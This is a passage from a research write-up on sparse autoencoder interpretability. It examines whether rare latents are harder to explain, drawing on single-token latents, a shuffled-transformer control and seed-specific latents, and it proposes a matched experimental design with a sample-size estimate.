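Only the first row describes latents that are very rare as defined here. The last row describes concepts, whose latents may fire much more often. The results from GPT-2 and Boltz-1 concern latents that would count as common in a dictionary with millions of latents, so they don't establish how interpretable very rare ones are.

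### Single-token latents and the shuffled transformer

A latent that fires on every occurrence of one token is trivial to explain. If rare latents were more often of this kind, their average score could be higher even if rare concepts were no easier to understand.

How rare a single-token latent is depends on its token. Bricken and colleagues found one that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. It fires on about one token in 5,000 because their training text contains many scientific papers. Under Zipf's law, a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If this held for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and each token had its own latent, about 82% of those latents would fire less than once in 100,000 tokens, but none would fire less than once in a million.

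Real dictionaries don't have a latent for every token. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token latents in small dictionaries, but in larger ones these split into latents for the same token in different contexts. For example, one of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the". A latent for "the" in physics papers is rarer than one for "the" in general, and harder to explain because the explanation has to identify the context as well as the word.

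Bricken and colleagues showed how much single-token latents can distort scores. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their trained transformer, which destroyed what the model had learned but kept the distribution of its weights. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model and had Claude explain the latents and predict their activations. The median score was higher than for the original model.

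This was because the shuffled model's dictionary had more single-token latents, which also fired on their token more consistently. Among the remaining latents, the original model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which scored about as badly as individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues also tested whether explanations predicted which tokens a latent makes more likely. The median accuracy was 74% for the original model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

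A high explanation score can therefore reflect a pattern in the text even when the model has learned nothing. The experiment didn't compare rare and common latents, so it doesn't show that single-token latents inflate the scores of rare ones in particular, but it does give a reason to control for single-token latents in such a comparison.

### Latents found under only one random seed

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting weights gives different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

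Only 42% of latents were shared between the first two SAEs. Across all nine, about 35% of an SAE's latents were seed-specific, meaning they appeared in no other SAE. Latents shared by more SAEs had higher detection scores on average. If seed-specific latents were also rarer, this pattern would be indirect evidence that rare latents are harder to interpret.

In Paulo and Belrose's frequency data, from 10 million tokens, the rarest latents appeared in only one SAE and the most common appeared in all nine. Between these extremes, though, latents with closer matches tended to fire less often, and many seed-specific latents fired more often than latents shared by all the SAEs. Low scores for seed-specific latents therefore don't show that rare latents score low. Paulo and Belrose didn't report detection scores by frequency separately for shared and seed-specific latents, which is the comparison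 needed here.

The trend also fits poorly with Peng and colleagues' theory, which predicts that dictionaries agree most on the most common features. It doesn't directly contradict the theory, because the theory assumes near-optimal training and a suitable sparsity, and because a latent's density can differ from the frequency of the feature it represents.

Some seed-specific latents have good explanations. One in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation had a detection score of 0.865, but the latent's best available match in the second SAE was almost unrelated to it. In the Boltz-1 study, the zinc and histidine latents also had poor matches under other seeds, even though protein annotations supported their descriptions. Discarding latents that did not recur across seeds would have removed some of that study's most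 specific findings.

In that study, nine of the 17 latents with close matches across seeds passed the intruder test, against eight of the other 124. Across the whole layer, latents that fired mostly on one type of amino acid were about three times as likely to have close matches, and adjusting for firing frequency didn't change this. The consistency of what a latent fires on can thus affect both its score and its chance of recurring, independently of its rarity.

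### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare rare and common latents from the same dictionary, with the same number of examples and equally difficult non-activating passages. It could work as follows:

1. Estimate densities on one sample of text and collect examples from another. A latent chosen because it fired rarely in one sample will often fire somewhat more in the next, so using the same text for both would bias the groups.
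2. Sample latents from several density ranges, such as one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, one in 100,000 to one in a million, and one in a million to one in 10 million. Keep very dense latents in a separate group.
3. For each latent, collect 40 passages for the explainer and 100 for the scorer, each from a different document. Draw them at random from all the latent's firings and discard near-duplicates.
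4. Match latents across density ranges by how many different tokens they fire on and how consistently they fire on them.
5. Give every latent the same mixture of random and near-miss passages on which it doesn't fire.
6. Repeat the test on an SAE trained on a shuffled copy of the model.

The fourth step needs a measure of token diversity. Gao and colleagues used the effective number of tokens,

$$m_i = \exp\left(-\sum_v q_{iv} \log q_{iv}\right).$$

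$q_{iv}$ is latent $i$'s average squared activation on token $v$, divided by the sum of these averages over all tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has $m_i = 1$, and one with the same average on 100 different tokens has $m_i = 100$. The estimate of $m_i$ depends on the number of firings, since ten firings can include at most ten different tokens. Researchers should therefore compute it from the same number of firings for every latent.

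This measure doesn't distinguish a latent that fires on every "the" from one that fires on "the" only in physics papers. Researchers also need the share of the token's occurrences on which the latent fires. That share is close to 100% for the first latent and small for the second.

Researchers could draw half of the non-activating passages from text that contains the latent's main token but doesn't activate it. An explanation that names only the token would then fail for the physics latent. A latent that fires on every occurrence of its token has no such passages, so researchers should report those latents separately. The other half could come from one random pool used for every latent. Weighting passages by their natural frequency would instead penalise rare latents for their low base rate, even if their explanations were as accurate as those of common latents.

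The groups don't need to be very large. Detection scores vary between latents with a standard deviation of about 0.15, judging by the spread in Paulo and colleagues' results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 between two groups, a standard test needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.03^2} \approx 390$$

latents in each. The main cost is finding the examples. With five firings per relevant document, 140 documents for a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens take about 7 billion tokens. For a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, the GPU in the earlier example could process that many in about a week if it computed only the sampled latents.

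The unmatched difference measures how interpretable a dictionary's rare latents are compared with its common ones, including any rare latents that are easy because they respond to one token, while the matched difference is closer to the effect of rarity itself. If rare latents did better before matching but not after, their advantage would come from the kind of patterns they respond to.

Researchers should also record the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions. If low scores among the rarest latents came mostly from poorly aligned ones, this would suggest that training had nearly stopped those latents from activating. That explanation would be less likely if well-aligned rare latents scored just as badly.

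An easier experiment could measure how much the shortage of examples matters. Researchers would take common latents, give the explainer only ten activating passages from two documents, and test the explanations on many other passages. Common latents have many examples, so the researchers could also compare these scores with those of explanations written from the full set. The drop in score would estimate how much limited evidence lowers the scores of rare latents, even if their meanings are just as clear.
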